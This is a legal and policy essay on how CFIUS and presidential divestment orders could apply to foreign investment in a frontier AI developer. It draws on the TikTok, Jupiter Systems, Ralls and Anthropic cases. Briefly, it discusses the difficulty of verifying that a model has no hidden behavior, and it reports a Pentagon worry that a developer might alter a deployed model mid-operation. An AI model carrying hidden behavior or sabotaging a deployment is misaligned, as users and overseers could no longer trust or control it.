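CFIUS has spent years trying to write terms for ByteDance, a Chinese software company whose product few outsiders understood. In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app with an American business, and later merged it into TikTok. The parties did not file the purchase with CFIUS. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets it used to run TikTok in the United States, along with the data it had collected from American users.

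Barron's noted in *Biden's U.S. Steel Decision Opens the Door to Government Meddling* that the government never enforced the order. Under Biden, officials negotiated with ByteDance instead, and the company submitted a detailed draft agreement in August 2022. It would have placed much of TikTok's American business in a separate subsidiary with government-approved directors. The American software company Oracle would have stored Americans' data, inspected the source code and checked that the app people downloaded was built from that code.

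Forbes reported in 2023 that a draft agreement would have let U.S. government agencies veto some executives and block changes to TikTok's content-moderation rules. If the company broke certain terms, officials could also have made it suspend the app in the United States.

These terms reached further into a product than anything in the US Steel agreement. Content moderation controls what a service shows people, so the closest equivalent at an AI company would be a veto over the rules that govern a chatbot's answers. Officials could connect these powers to a foreign owner because ByteDance owned TikTok outright and they feared that the Chinese government would use the app to spread propaganda. A similar veto over a chatbot would be much harder to justify if the only foreign shareholder were a fund with a small stake and no influence over the product.

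Officials rejected the draft anyway because they did not trust ByteDance to comply and did not think they could detect violations. In the court case that followed, the government described a code base of about two billion lines and cited Oracle's estimate that reviewing it would take three years. The code also kept changing. Under the draft, ByteDance would still have developed the recommendation algorithm in China, and some American data would still have gone there.

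CFIUS must consider this verification problem under the statute, and it would also arise with AI. An auditor can check who copied a model's weights or opened a training file. It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden behavior, because its abilities and tendencies are encoded in billions of numbers that no one can simply read. Terms that control access are therefore likely to be more credible than promises about how a model will behave.

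Congress took over in April 2024 with a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that put the American app under a new joint venture. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture took charge of protecting American data, securing the algorithm and moderating content.

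The statute that finally produced the sale covers apps that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls, generally through a stake of at least 20%. It would not help against most foreign investors in frontier developers, because Japan and the Gulf states are not on that list.

### Six terms for a frontier developer

Take the $400 billion developer that is a TID US business because it holds users' health data. A sovereign fund pays $24 billion for 6% of it and receives a board observer but no vetoes. The government might propose these six terms:

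| Draft term | Ordinary, novel or beyond the statute? | What it would direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The observer leaves the room when directors discuss unreleased models, and no one from the fund may see weights, training code or user data. | Ordinary | Nothing |
| 2. The company keeps its weights and user data in the United States, under a security officer whom the government approves. | Ordinary in form | Where the company trains and runs models |
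| 3. For five years, the company keeps supplying the agencies that already use its models. | Ordinary in form, but needs a link to the fund | Possibly military use |
| 4. The company may not cut its research budget or close a laboratory without the consent of a golden shareholder. | Novel, and probably beyond the statute for this fund | Research, by preventing cuts |
| 5. The company may not release a new model until a government laboratory has tested it for dangerous capabilities and approved it. | Beyond the statute | Release |
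| 6. The company drops its limits on military use and trains models for tasks that the Pentagon chooses. | Beyond the statute | Research and military use |

The first term directly addresses what the fund could learn through its observer. It would also place little burden on the developer, since few companies want an investor to have copies of their most valuable files.

The second could be expensive. If the developer planned to train its next model in a data center in the Gulf, where power and money are plentiful, the rule would stop it. CFIUS could justify the restriction if the fund's government might gain access to the weights there. It would have a harder time justifying a ban on using a secure data center in Canada.

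The third term resembles the supply promises in CFIUS's annual report, but that resemblance does not establish the missing nexus. This fund has no power to make the developer drop a government customer, so CFIUS would need evidence that the fund had applied pressure in some other way. The wording would also matter, because a promise to supply models on the company's usual terms would keep its limits on military use, while a promise to supply them "for any lawful purpose" would remove those limits and make the third term the same as the sixth.

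The US Steel precedent gives the fourth term only limited support. CFIUS feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research, and a foreign buyer that gained control of a developer might do the same, but this fund could not. Even where the term was lawful, the government could only block research cuts, and the company would still choose its projects.

The sixth term would require the developer to work for the Pentagon, although the fund did not set the company's limits on military use and cannot veto military contracts.

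A developer might agree to the fifth term even though CFIUS probably could not impose it. The danger that a user will misuse a powerful model has nothing to do with who owns 6% of the company. A narrower version could be lawful, such as a test for back doors if the fund's engineers had worked on the model. Some developers already let government researchers test models before release, so the term might look like a small concession to a company in a hurry to close a funding round. But signing would give the government a veto over the company's releases and turn a voluntary practice into a duty, with a maximum penalty of at least $24 billion for each breach.

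## Ordering divestment and enforcing the order in court

The President's power to block a deal or order a sale comes from subsection (d) of section 721. Its first paragraph lets the President choose "such action" as seems fitting, and decide how long it should last, in order to "suspend or prohibit" a covered transaction that endangers national security. If a party resists, the third paragraph lets the President direct the Attorney General to "seek appropriate relief, including divestment relief" in a federal district court.

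No Attorney General had gone to court to enforce a divestment order until February 2026, when the Department of Justice filed *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), a complaint against the Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems, a small Californian company. Three months later, a judge transferred control of Jupiter from its owner to a receiver, a manager whom the court appoints and supervises. No other case under section 721 has come so close to a takeover of an American company.

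### Could a President use this text to run a company?

The argument that it could rests on the words "such action", which leave the choice of means to the President. Presidents have used those words to impose duties on the American business as well as the foreign buyer.

The President's action must suspend or prohibit a transaction. Ordering a fund to sell its shares in an AI developer meets this requirement because it prohibits the fund's investment. But if the President orders the developer to train a model for the Pentagon, the fund still owns the same shares, so no transaction has been suspended or prohibited.

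The rest of the statute supports this narrower reading. Congress put the power to set conditions in a different subsection, gave it to CFIUS, and limited it to addressing risks that arise from the deal. Those limits would be pointless if subsection (d) already let the President give a company any order that seemed useful.

A President can still combine the two powers, in effect prohibiting an investment unless the companies accept his terms, as Trump did with US Steel. A developer that refuses the terms loses only the investment.

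The word "suspend" could in theory allow a President to suspend a completed investment for a long period and keep the company under interim restrictions throughout. No President is known to have tried this, and the longer the suspension lasted, the harder it would be to explain why the government had not ordered a sale instead.

### The orders since 1990

Presidents have issued eleven known orders blocking or undoing a deal under section 721:

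| Date | Foreign buyer | American business | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | CATIC (China) | MAMCO, aircraft parts | Sell within three months |
| September 2012 | Ralls (Chinese owners) | Wind farm sites in Oregon | Sell within 90 days |
| December 2016 | Fujian Grand Chip (China) | US business of Aixtron, a German maker of chipmaking equipment | Blocked |
| September 2017 | Canyon Bridge (Chinese state funding) | Lattice, chips | Blocked |
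| March 2018 | Broadcom (Singapore) | Qualcomm, chips | Blocked |
| March 2020 | Beijing Shiji (China) | StayNTouch, hotel software | Sell within 120 days |
| August 2020 | ByteDance (China) | Musical.ly, video app | Sell within 90 days |
| May 2024 | MineOne (Chinese owners) | Site of a cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming | Sell within 120 days |
| January 2025 | Nippon Steel (Japan) | US Steel | Blocked, then allowed with conditions in June 2025 |
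| July 2025 | Suirui (China) | Jupiter Systems, video walls | Sell within 120 days |
| January 2026 | HieFo (controlled by a Chinese citizen) | Emcore's digital chips business | Sell within 180 days |

The targets vary widely. The cryptocurrency mine was a target because of its location, which Dechert puts within a mile of a strategic military installation. Nine of the eleven buyers had Chinese owners or funding.

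All eleven deals involved a whole company, a line of business or a piece of property. No President has publicly ordered a foreign fund to give up a few percent of an American company. The law has covered most such stakes only since 2020, and investors who expect an order can sell quietly, as Prosperity7 did with its shares in Rain.

The only known divestment order from 2026 is against HieFo, a Delaware corporation with its offices in California, which bought the Emcore business, including a chip factory, in April 2024. Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) gives the deadline for the sale as July 1, 2026, unless CFIUS extended it. The order required HieFo to give up what it had bought from Emcore, but not to close or sell itself. Likewise, if an American AI developer whose controlling founder is a foreign citizen bought a chip startup, the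 President could order it to sell the startup, but would have no transaction to undo in the developer's original business.

### What a divestment order contains

The Jupiter order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025), is a good guide to what an AI developer and its investor might face. These are its main terms:

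- *Sale.* Suirui had 120 days to give up all its interests in Jupiter, including source code and customer contracts. CFIUS could extend the deadline and attach conditions to the extension.
- *Access.* Suirui's staff immediately lost access to Jupiter's source code, technical information, computer systems, products, records and American facilities. The two companies had seven days to set up whatever controls CFIUS considered necessary.
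- *Freeze.* Neither company could reorganize Jupiter or move its assets in a way that would obstruct the sale.
- *Choice of buyer.* Suirui had to name its intended buyer and give CFIUS 30 days to object.
- *Copies.* Suirui had to certify that it had destroyed or handed over every copy of Jupiter's source code and intellectual property. CFIUS could order an audit, at no cost to itself.
- *Inspection.* Officials could enter the companies' premises in the United States, copy records, audit computer systems and interview staff on any matter related to the order.
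- *Reports.* Both companies had to certify every week that they were complying and describe their progress toward a sale.

Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm's Divestment of EMCORE Corporation's Digital Chips Business* (2026) describes similar terms in the HieFo order on inspections, interviews and the destruction of copies.

Several of the Jupiter terms bound the American company itself. One required Jupiter to give up its rights in assets that its Hong Kong and Shenzhen subsidiaries had acquired or created since the purchase, unless CFIUS allowed an exception. A comparable order could force an AI developer to cut its ties to a research office abroad that had developed under foreign ownership.

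Still, every term of the order kept Suirui away from Jupiter, preserved the company for a buyer, or let officials check compliance. The order did not dictate what Jupiter made or whom it served. One clause let CFIUS impose further conditions, but only to reduce risks "arising from the Transaction" and only until CFIUS had verified the sale.

That end date depends partly on CFIUS, which can extend the deadline, object to buyers and decide whether the sale is complete. Once the companies certify that they have finished, the order gives officials 90 days to finish their checks. Until the companies certify, it sets no limit on how long inspections and reports may continue. An official who wanted to keep watching a developer would therefore have some reason to withhold approval.

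Deletion of copied software is hard to verify. Inspectors may enter premises only in the United States, so for a copy in Beijing they would have to rely on Suirui's certificate and whatever an auditor managed to see there. An order can end an investor's access to a developer's future models, but inspectors would have the same difficulty confirming that the investor had deleted model weights it had already copied.

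### How the Jupiter case reached the President

Jupiter, which has about 30 employees, makes processors that display many video feeds across a wall of screens. The Wire China, a magazine that investigates Chinese business, reported that every branch of the US military and a government laboratory that researches nuclear weapons had bought Jupiter's products.

Suirui, a videoconferencing company in Beijing, bought Jupiter from a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn in February 2020 for $7.5 million. Neither Suirui nor Jupiter told CFIUS about the purchase. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that Suirui thought the deal was too small to report, given what compliance might cost.

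Accounts differ on how Suirui treated Jupiter after buying it. Sidney Rittenberg Jr., whom Suirui had put in charge of Jupiter, said he refused requests from Suirui's founder for software code and customer data. He resigned after the founder demoted him in late 2023. Jupiter's head of sales at the time said Suirui then gained access to the whole system. But Jupiter's director of operations told the court that Suirui had followed Jupiter's finances and never sought its technical data.

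CFIUS contacted Jupiter in March 2024, and the companies filed a notice that October. In December CFIUS told them the purchase endangered national security, because someone could use Jupiter's products to read government data or disable critical systems. It also pointed to China Mobile, which held 8.9% of Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. China Mobile is state-owned, and the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company.

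CFIUS first offered to let Suirui keep Jupiter if it became a passive owner with restricted access to Jupiter's products and systems. US citizens would have held the top jobs, and independent auditors would have checked the company's cybersecurity. The companies turned down these terms. In January 2025 CFIUS rejected their notice because they had answered its questions late, and they refused to file another.

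The Treasury then opened a review itself in April. CFIUS concluded that mitigation would no longer be enough and offered the companies terms for voluntarily abandoning the purchase. They rejected those terms too, and Trump issued his order on July 8.

### From the order to the lawsuit

The order's first deadline was in early November 2025. CFIUS agencies extended it by 60 days and then again to February 3, 2026. They warned they would consider another extension only if Suirui produced comprehensive sale terms by January 20, which it did not do.

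Suirui also had to satisfy the Chinese government. Its founder told American officials in December that after every meeting with them he reported to the Chinese authorities. According to court filings, NanoLumens, an American display company, proposed to buy Jupiter for less than $10.5 million, and Suirui refused. Jupiter's director of operations testified that Suirui didn't expect Beijing to approve an American buyer. NanoLumens's chief executive, however, recalled only limited, exploratory talks. Discussions with at least three Emirati companies also failed.

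Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that CFIUS can fine companies for breaching divestment terms, but a fine would have left Suirui in control of Jupiter. On February 9 the Justice Department sued, asking the court to order the sale and to transfer Suirui's shares and assets to an independent fiduciary until a buyer was ready. Soon afterwards it asked for a receiver to run Jupiter while the case continued.

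Suirui replied that it was willing to sell on reasonable terms and that the government had waited years without showing any harm. It also argued that a receiver could drive away customers and staff, and raised a due process defense.

### Why the judge appointed a receiver

Judge Amir Ali granted the government's request on May 26, 2026. He was not persuaded by the due process defense, and neither side disputed that Suirui had failed to sell. He required the government to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm and concluded that it had, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026). He did not treat the President's finding as enough to prove that Jupiter needed a receiver immediately.

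He identified Suirui's control itself as the harm. The government did not have to prove that Suirui had planted a flaw or stolen data, because a Chinese owner could do so and Chinese law could oblige it to help the intelligence services. Monitoring, more reports or another extension would have left Suirui in control. He found "no remedy short of transferring Suirui's control of Jupiter Systems to a receiver" that would deal with the danger during the case, according to the Congressional Research Service, which quotes the opinion.

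The judge acknowledged that a receivership was extraordinary and might disrupt the business. He gave that disruption less weight because Suirui was partly responsible for the trouble and had many earlier chances to sell. He also reasoned that Congress had expressly authorized divestment, which is more drastic than a temporary loss of control.

The court could put a receiver in charge of the company because the owner had not complied with the President's lawful order to divest. The same reasoning would not support a receivership meant to make an AI developer change its products, since there would be no divestment order for the receiver to help carry out.

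### Who controlled Jupiter after the ruling

| Who | Position after May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suirui | Still owned its shares but had lost operational control |
| The receiver | Ran the company day to day |
| The district court | Directed the receiver and had to approve major decisions |
| CFIUS | Could inspect, object to a buyer and set further conditions tied to the purchase |
| The President | Could issue further orders about the purchase or about Suirui |

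The receiver was Bradley Sharp, the head of a restructuring firm. The day after his appointment, he told Jupiter's employees that he had taken control. He also suspended its chief executive and another senior manager, both of whom had also worked for Suirui. He told The Wire China that his immediate task was to "maintain the business as it currently exists". Jupiter Systems (2026) likewise assured customers in a notice that it was operating as usual.

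The companies had appealed by May 29 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*). On June 3 the judge refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. A week later, in their formal answer to the lawsuit, the companies argued among other things that the receivership went further than any legitimate security concern required.

Meanwhile Jupiter was running out of money. Sharp reported on June 17 that the company's cash would last until about mid-July. Jupiter was still in business in August, but The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II* reported that it had recently had less than $1 million in the bank and that only Suirui had offered to rescue it. There appears to have been no sale or appeals court decision since then.

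The government added to Jupiter's difficulties in October 2025, when the Air Force stopped buying its products, citing the President's order, although another part of the Defense Department was buying them again by December. If Jupiter fails, the military will lose a supplier it has used for more than twenty years. Freshfields considers the ruling a significant win for CFIUS but argues that a voluntary sale would have removed the danger sooner and preserved more of the company's value.

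### Why a receiver is different from presidential control

Truman put his own Secretary of Commerce in charge of the steel mills, whereas Jupiter's receiver took directions from a judge. An official who wanted Jupiter to change its products could not tell the receiver to do it. The government would have had to ask the court and explain how the change helped enforce the ban on Suirui's ownership.

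The government has more influence over a receivership than an ordinary litigant might. It proposed the terms of Jupiter's receivership, and the judge largely accepted them because the companies had insisted on keeping Suirui in control and offered few changes. Courts also tend to defer to the executive branch on national security. A judge might well agree to have an AI developer's receiver move model weights to a safer data center if the foreign owner's staff knew how to get into the old one. A request that the developer drop its limits on military use would be much harder to connect to the foreign owner.

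Officials could also influence a receiver as customers of the developer. A developer that had lost its owner's funding might need a large Pentagon contract to survive, and the receiver could ask the court for permission to sign one. The receiver would be making a business decision under financial pressure, and could refuse the contract.

### If a foreigner owns the whole developer

Suppose a foreign company buys all of a small frontier developer, the President orders it to sell, and it stalls as Suirui did. The Jupiter ruling would give the government a strong case for appointing a receiver. The receiver could cut off the owner's access to the weights, suspend managers who answered to the owner, and keep the service running for customers.

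Preserving an AI developer would be much harder than preserving Jupiter, which can keep selling much the same processors for some time. A frontier developer that stops training new models soon falls behind. If the receiver needed the court's approval for major decisions, those would presumably include a training run costing billions of dollars, and perhaps the release of a powerful model. The judge would then have to rule on decisions the company's executives normally make, or leave them until after the sale.

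A receivership could therefore slow a developer considerably even if no one ordered it to slow down. This might suit a government that wanted a foreign-owned company to pause, but it would probably disappoint one that wanted the company to build something faster.

The developer might also fall apart before anyone bought it. A receiver can give instructions to employees but cannot stop researchers from resigning, and much of a developer's value lies in what they know. An owner facing a forced sale also has little reason to keep paying for computing power, and the government might see any money it did offer as a way to regain influence. Jupiter, which had about 30 employees, got into serious trouble, and a developer that spends billions of dollars a year could run out of cash much faster.

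### If a foreigner owns a few percent

Suppose a sovereign fund owns 6% of the $400 billion developer from the earlier examples, has a board observer and holds no vetoes. If the fund might threaten national security in the President's judgment, the President would most naturally order it to sell its shares, give up its observer and return any confidential documents.

If the fund refused to divest, a court could bar it from voting and transfer its shares to a trustee for sale. The trustee would get only the fund's 6% of the votes and its claim to 6% of the company's value, so it would have no more power over the developer's research or releases than the fund had.

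The Jupiter case shows that forced divestment applies to the foreign owner's shares. Before CFIUS became involved, Suirui had transferred 5.4% of Jupiter to its former chief executive and 1.2% to the firm Europa Partners. According to the Justice Department's complaint, the President's order does not apply to those shares. The receiver could still run the whole company because Suirui's remaining 93.4% had given Suirui control of it.

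A court would have little reason to appoint a receiver over a developer in which the foreign fund held only 6%. The judge in the Jupiter case chose that remedy because every milder one left a dangerous owner in control. The fund does not control the developer, and taking away its votes and its observer would remove whatever influence it had. A receivership would also harm the developer's other shareholders and its employees, who had not disobeyed any order, whereas Suirui had caused some of its own losses by failing to sell.

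The answer could change if a small investor had unusual powers. For example, a foreign fund with a 9% stake might be able to veto the developer's budget and dismiss its chief executive. A court might suspend those rights, or let an independent trustee use them until the fund sold its stake. The trustee could then block spending, so the developer would have to bargain with someone it had not chosen. But the trustee would hold the veto only to keep the fund from using it, and suspending the veto would usually be simpler.

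An order against a small investor could still intrude on the developer. If it used the Jupiter terms, the developer would have to report every week and open its records and computer systems to officials checking whether the fund still had access. The officials might learn a lot about how the company secures its models. But the inspections would have to concern the order and would not give officials authority to change the models.

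### Can officials steer ownership by approving the buyer?

CFIUS needs some control over the sale, because otherwise a foreign owner could transfer the company to a friend. The Jupiter order gives CFIUS much more control than that requires. In deciding whether to object to a sale, CFIUS may consider whether the buyer is American-owned, has ties to Suirui and will help carry out the order. It may also consider whether the sale would itself threaten national security, and whether it achieves the divestment to CFIUS's satisfaction "and in its discretion".

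The order does not let officials name a buyer or set a price, but they can reject one proposed buyer after another as the seller's deadline approaches. A seller with little time left will probably approach buyers it expects officials to accept.

The government probably has its best chance to influence what a developer does when the whole company is for sale. Suppose two American companies want to buy it, and one would keep the developer's limits on military use while the other would drop them. Officials could object to the first purchase and let the second proceed. The developer's policy would then change without any official ordering it.

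An objection on those grounds would be hard to defend, since the President's finding concerned the foreign owner and both bidders are American. But it is not clear who would challenge it. The foreign seller mainly wants to be paid, and the rejected bidder might struggle to show that it had any right to the company. Officials would also be unlikely to cite military use when the order allows them to cite national security in general terms.

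CFIUS might instead approve a buyer in return for promises. The Jupiter order lets it attach conditions to the divestment that it considers necessary for national security. But its statutory power to set conditions applies to the parties to the covered transaction, and an American who buys the company from the foreign owner was not one of them. CFIUS would have a stronger legal position if the buyer volunteered its promises, and a buyer that badly wanted the company might do so before the 30 days ran out.

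Steering the sale of a 6% stake would achieve much less. Private companies often restrict who may buy their shares, so the developer might also have a say in who the buyer is, as Anthropic did when it ruled out Saudi investors during the sale of FTX's stake. Even if officials got the shares to an American investor who shared their views, that investor would have at most 6% of the votes, and under a structure like Anthropic's, the founders and the trust could carry on as before.

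## Challenging an order: Ralls and what courts will and will not review

A company that challenges a section 721 order in court can usually contest how the government reached its decision, but not whether the decision was right. In the leading case, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that President Obama had violated Ralls's right to due process.

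### The Oregon wind farms

Ralls was an American corporation owned by two Chinese nationals who were executives of Sany, a Chinese wind turbine manufacturer. In March 2012, Ralls bought four companies that held the rights to develop wind farms in north-central Oregon. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls did not notify CFIUS until June, after the purchase had closed.

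CFIUS concluded that the purchase threatened national security. In July and August it issued temporary orders that stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the sites, and in September Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither CFIUS nor the President told Ralls what the danger was or showed it the evidence.

Ralls sued, and the district court dismissed the case. According to Wakeman's *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (2014), the judge reasoned that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that a President might undo the purchase, and had given up its chance to ask for a review beforehand. The D.C. Circuit reversed the dismissal.

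Section 721 bars judicial review of the President's actions, so the appeals court first had to decide whether it could hear the case. It held that the bar did not cover a constitutional challenge to the procedure leading up to the order. Courts require clear and convincing evidence before concluding that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims, and the judges found none in the statute or its history.

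The government also relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to the President and Congress. The judges agreed that they could not decide whether the wind farms endangered the country. But Ralls was asking for notice and evidence, and courts can judge whether a procedure was fair even in national security cases. The D.C. Circuit had already done so for groups that the State Department listed as foreign terrorist organizations.

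The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause protects only certain interests, including property. Ralls had a property interest because it owned the four companies outright under state law. The known risk of a presidential order did not remove that interest, because the government cannot weaken a property right by announcing that it may take the property later. Ralls also had not waived its rights by closing the deal first, since CFIUS's regulations let parties file before or after closing.

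The court then weighed Ralls's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for secrecy. It held that before a President issues such an order, the company must receive:

- notice of the action the government intends to take;
- access to the unclassified evidence behind it;
- a chance to rebut that evidence.

CFIUS can provide all of this during its review. The company has no right to see classified evidence, and the President does not have to reveal his reasoning. Ralls had met with CFIUS and given it information, but that was not enough, because Ralls did not know which concerns it had to answer.

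The D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the district court, and in November 2014 the government gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents. A law firm writing on Mondaq was surprised that officials claimed executive privilege, a right to keep internal deliberations confidential, over only parts of two documents. The disclosure did not change the decision that Ralls had to sell. The two sides settled in late 2015 on terms that let Ralls transfer the four companies to another buyer.

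### Could a developer argue that an order exceeds the statute?

A developer that received an order about its models would probably argue that the President had no power to issue it. Ralls made a version of this argument, claiming that Obama's order went beyond section 721. In February 2013 the district judge, Amy Berman Jackson, dismissed that claim, holding that the statute barred her from reviewing it. Ralls did not appeal that part of her decision, so the D.C. Circuit never ruled on it.

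A developer might argue that a President who exceeds a statute also violates the separation of powers. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), where it held that exceeding a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It distinguished *Youngstown* because Truman had not claimed that any statute authorized him to seize the steel mills. A President who cited section 721 would be claiming statutory authority, even if the claim was weak.

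The wording of the bar gives the developer a better argument. Section 721(e) bars review of the President's actions under paragraph (d)(1), the power to suspend or prohibit a covered transaction, and of the two findings that the President must make. An order to train a model for the Pentagon would not suspend or prohibit a transaction, so the developer could argue that it was not an action under (d)(1). The judges would then have to interpret the President's power, as the developer wants, to decide whether the bar applied.

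This argument fits the text well, but no appeals court has ruled on it. It would be much weaker against an order that prohibited an investment and also gave the developer duties, such as the inspections and weekly reports in the Jupiter order, because the government could describe those duties as part of the prohibition.

### Why CFIUS's conditions are easier to challenge

Since 2018, section 721(e) has allowed civil actions challenging an action or finding under section 721 only in the D.C. Circuit. If the judges need classified or privileged information to decide the case, the government gives it to them privately, without showing it to the company.

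The bar on judicial review covers the President's decisions but does not mention the conditions that CFIUS imposes under a different subsection. A developer could therefore ask the D.C. Circuit to strike down a condition on the grounds that the risk did not arise from the foreign investment, or that CFIUS gave no adequate reason for the condition. The developer would have a strong case if, for example, CFIUS forbade it to release any model without a government laboratory's approval and its only foreign shareholder was a fund with a 6% stake.

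Ralls brought claims of this kind against CFIUS's temporary orders. The government argued that the claims were moot because the President's order had replaced the temporary ones. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because CFIUS orders typically last no more than 90 days, too short for a lawsuit to finish, and Ralls planned to buy more wind farms and might well face another such order. The judges left the merits to the district court, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), and the parties settled before any court ruled on them.

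Few developers will sue, though, while CFIUS is still deciding whether to let them have the money.

A 2026 case about the Chinese drone maker DJI suggests what judges might expect CFIUS to show them. The Pentagon had put DJI on a public list of Chinese military companies. A district court upheld the listing, but the D.C. Circuit partly reversed that decision on August 14. Fan (2026), in *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist*, quotes the judges as finding "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. They held that the lower court should not have upheld that belief on the unclassified record alone.

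DJI remains on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence, Tom's Hardware reported in *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. An agency may therefore be able to withhold its reasons from the company, but it has to show them to a court. That would help a developer fighting a CFIUS condition but would do little against a presidential order, since judges cannot review the President's findings.

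### Due process as a defense in the Jupiter case

When the Justice Department sued to make Suirui sell Jupiter Systems, the two companies answered that the President's order was invalid because CFIUS had not shown them the unclassified record. The department replied that the district court could not consider that defense, since section 721(e) requires challenges to be brought in the D.C. Circuit.

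The companies argued that the rule applies to lawsuits against the government, not to defenses in lawsuits the government brings. They also quoted a recent Supreme Court statement that stopping defendants from contesting the legality of an order enforced against them raises "significant questions under the Due Process Clause". Judge Ali agreed that they could raise the defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, he found nothing in section 721 that bars constitutional defenses in enforcement cases.

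He then held that the companies had received enough process. Since *Ralls*, CFIUS has usually tried to meet its duty by writing to the parties with its concerns and the unclassified grounds for them, and inviting a reply. Suirui and Jupiter said that such a summary could not replace the evidence itself. The judge found that CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence it relied on, and that the companies had a chance to rebut them.

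If this preliminary decision survives the companies' appeal, the government will be able to satisfy the right that Ralls won by disclosing far fewer than 3,487 pages. Officials choose what goes into a summary, and a company cannot easily tell what they left out.

A specific letter could still help an AI developer when the government's concern is technical. If officials feared that a fund's board observer could copy the model's weights, the developer might be able to prove from its access records that this was impossible. If the letter mentioned only "access to sensitive technology," the developer would not know which records to produce.

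### Does the American company have rights of its own?

Ralls owned the companies that the President ordered it to sell. When a foreign fund invests in a frontier developer, the fund owns the shares. If the President orders the fund to sell them to someone else, the developer normally keeps the money it raised by issuing them.

The developer's own rights may nevertheless be essential, because a sovereign fund may not have any. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Due Process Clause does not protect a foreign state, because a state is not a "person" under the clause, and has treated an agency under a state's close control the same way. Those cases concerned whether plaintiffs could sue foreign states in American courts. No court appears to have applied them to a sovereign wealth fund under section 721, but the government would have good reason to ask one to do so.

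The developer clearly has a protected interest if the order affects its own property. It owns its weights, computers, records and offices, whoever its shareholders are. If an order gave a custodian control of the weights, the developer would be entitled to notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond.

The developer's property interest is weaker if the government blocks an investment that has not closed. The developer may have a signed contract, but according to the note on Mondaq, *Ralls* did not decide whether a binding contract is enough. Investment contracts also often make closing conditional on CFIUS clearance. The government could then compare the developer to the company in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), whose legal hold on Iranian assets was too contingent to support a claim for compensation when the President canceled it.

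In the Jupiter case, the American company and its Chinese owner, Suirui, both raised due process, and the judge considered whether both had received enough of it. The case offers only modest support for an independent developer, since Suirui owned more than 93% of Jupiter.

A company can also have a protected interest in its reputation if the government stigmatizes it and takes away a legal right. Courts call this the "stigma-plus" test. On August 18, 2026, four days after the DJI ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied it to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on the same list. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain federal contracts. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before listing it.

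Hesai won its case, but the court left the company on the list while the Pentagon went through the proper steps, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026).

A section 721 order would usually stigmatize the foreign investor, since the President's finding concerns what that investor might do. A developer would have a stigma-plus claim only if the government branded the developer itself as dangerous and took away something like its right to compete for contracts. The Pentagon did both to Anthropic in 2026, under laws other than section 721.

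### How courts treated a security label on an AI developer

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million, and that fall it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

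On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, and warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

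The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, which send challenges to different courts. The company therefore brought two lawsuits, and the results conflict:

| Issue | Federal district court in San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and a designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
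| Did the statute allow it? | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic get due process? | No, because it had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it got prompt notice and could contest the exclusion afterward |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, because the Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

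Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memo that contained the government's whole rationale, including a warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it.

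Judge Lin cited *Ralls* here. If the Pentagon had told Anthropic about its concern in advance, the company could have corrected the error. She accepted that a real emergency can justify giving notice only after acting, but the government had not shown one.

She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. According to the memo, the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic that a deal was "very close", which made little sense if they feared sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also counted against the government, because it implied that the company was essential to national security.

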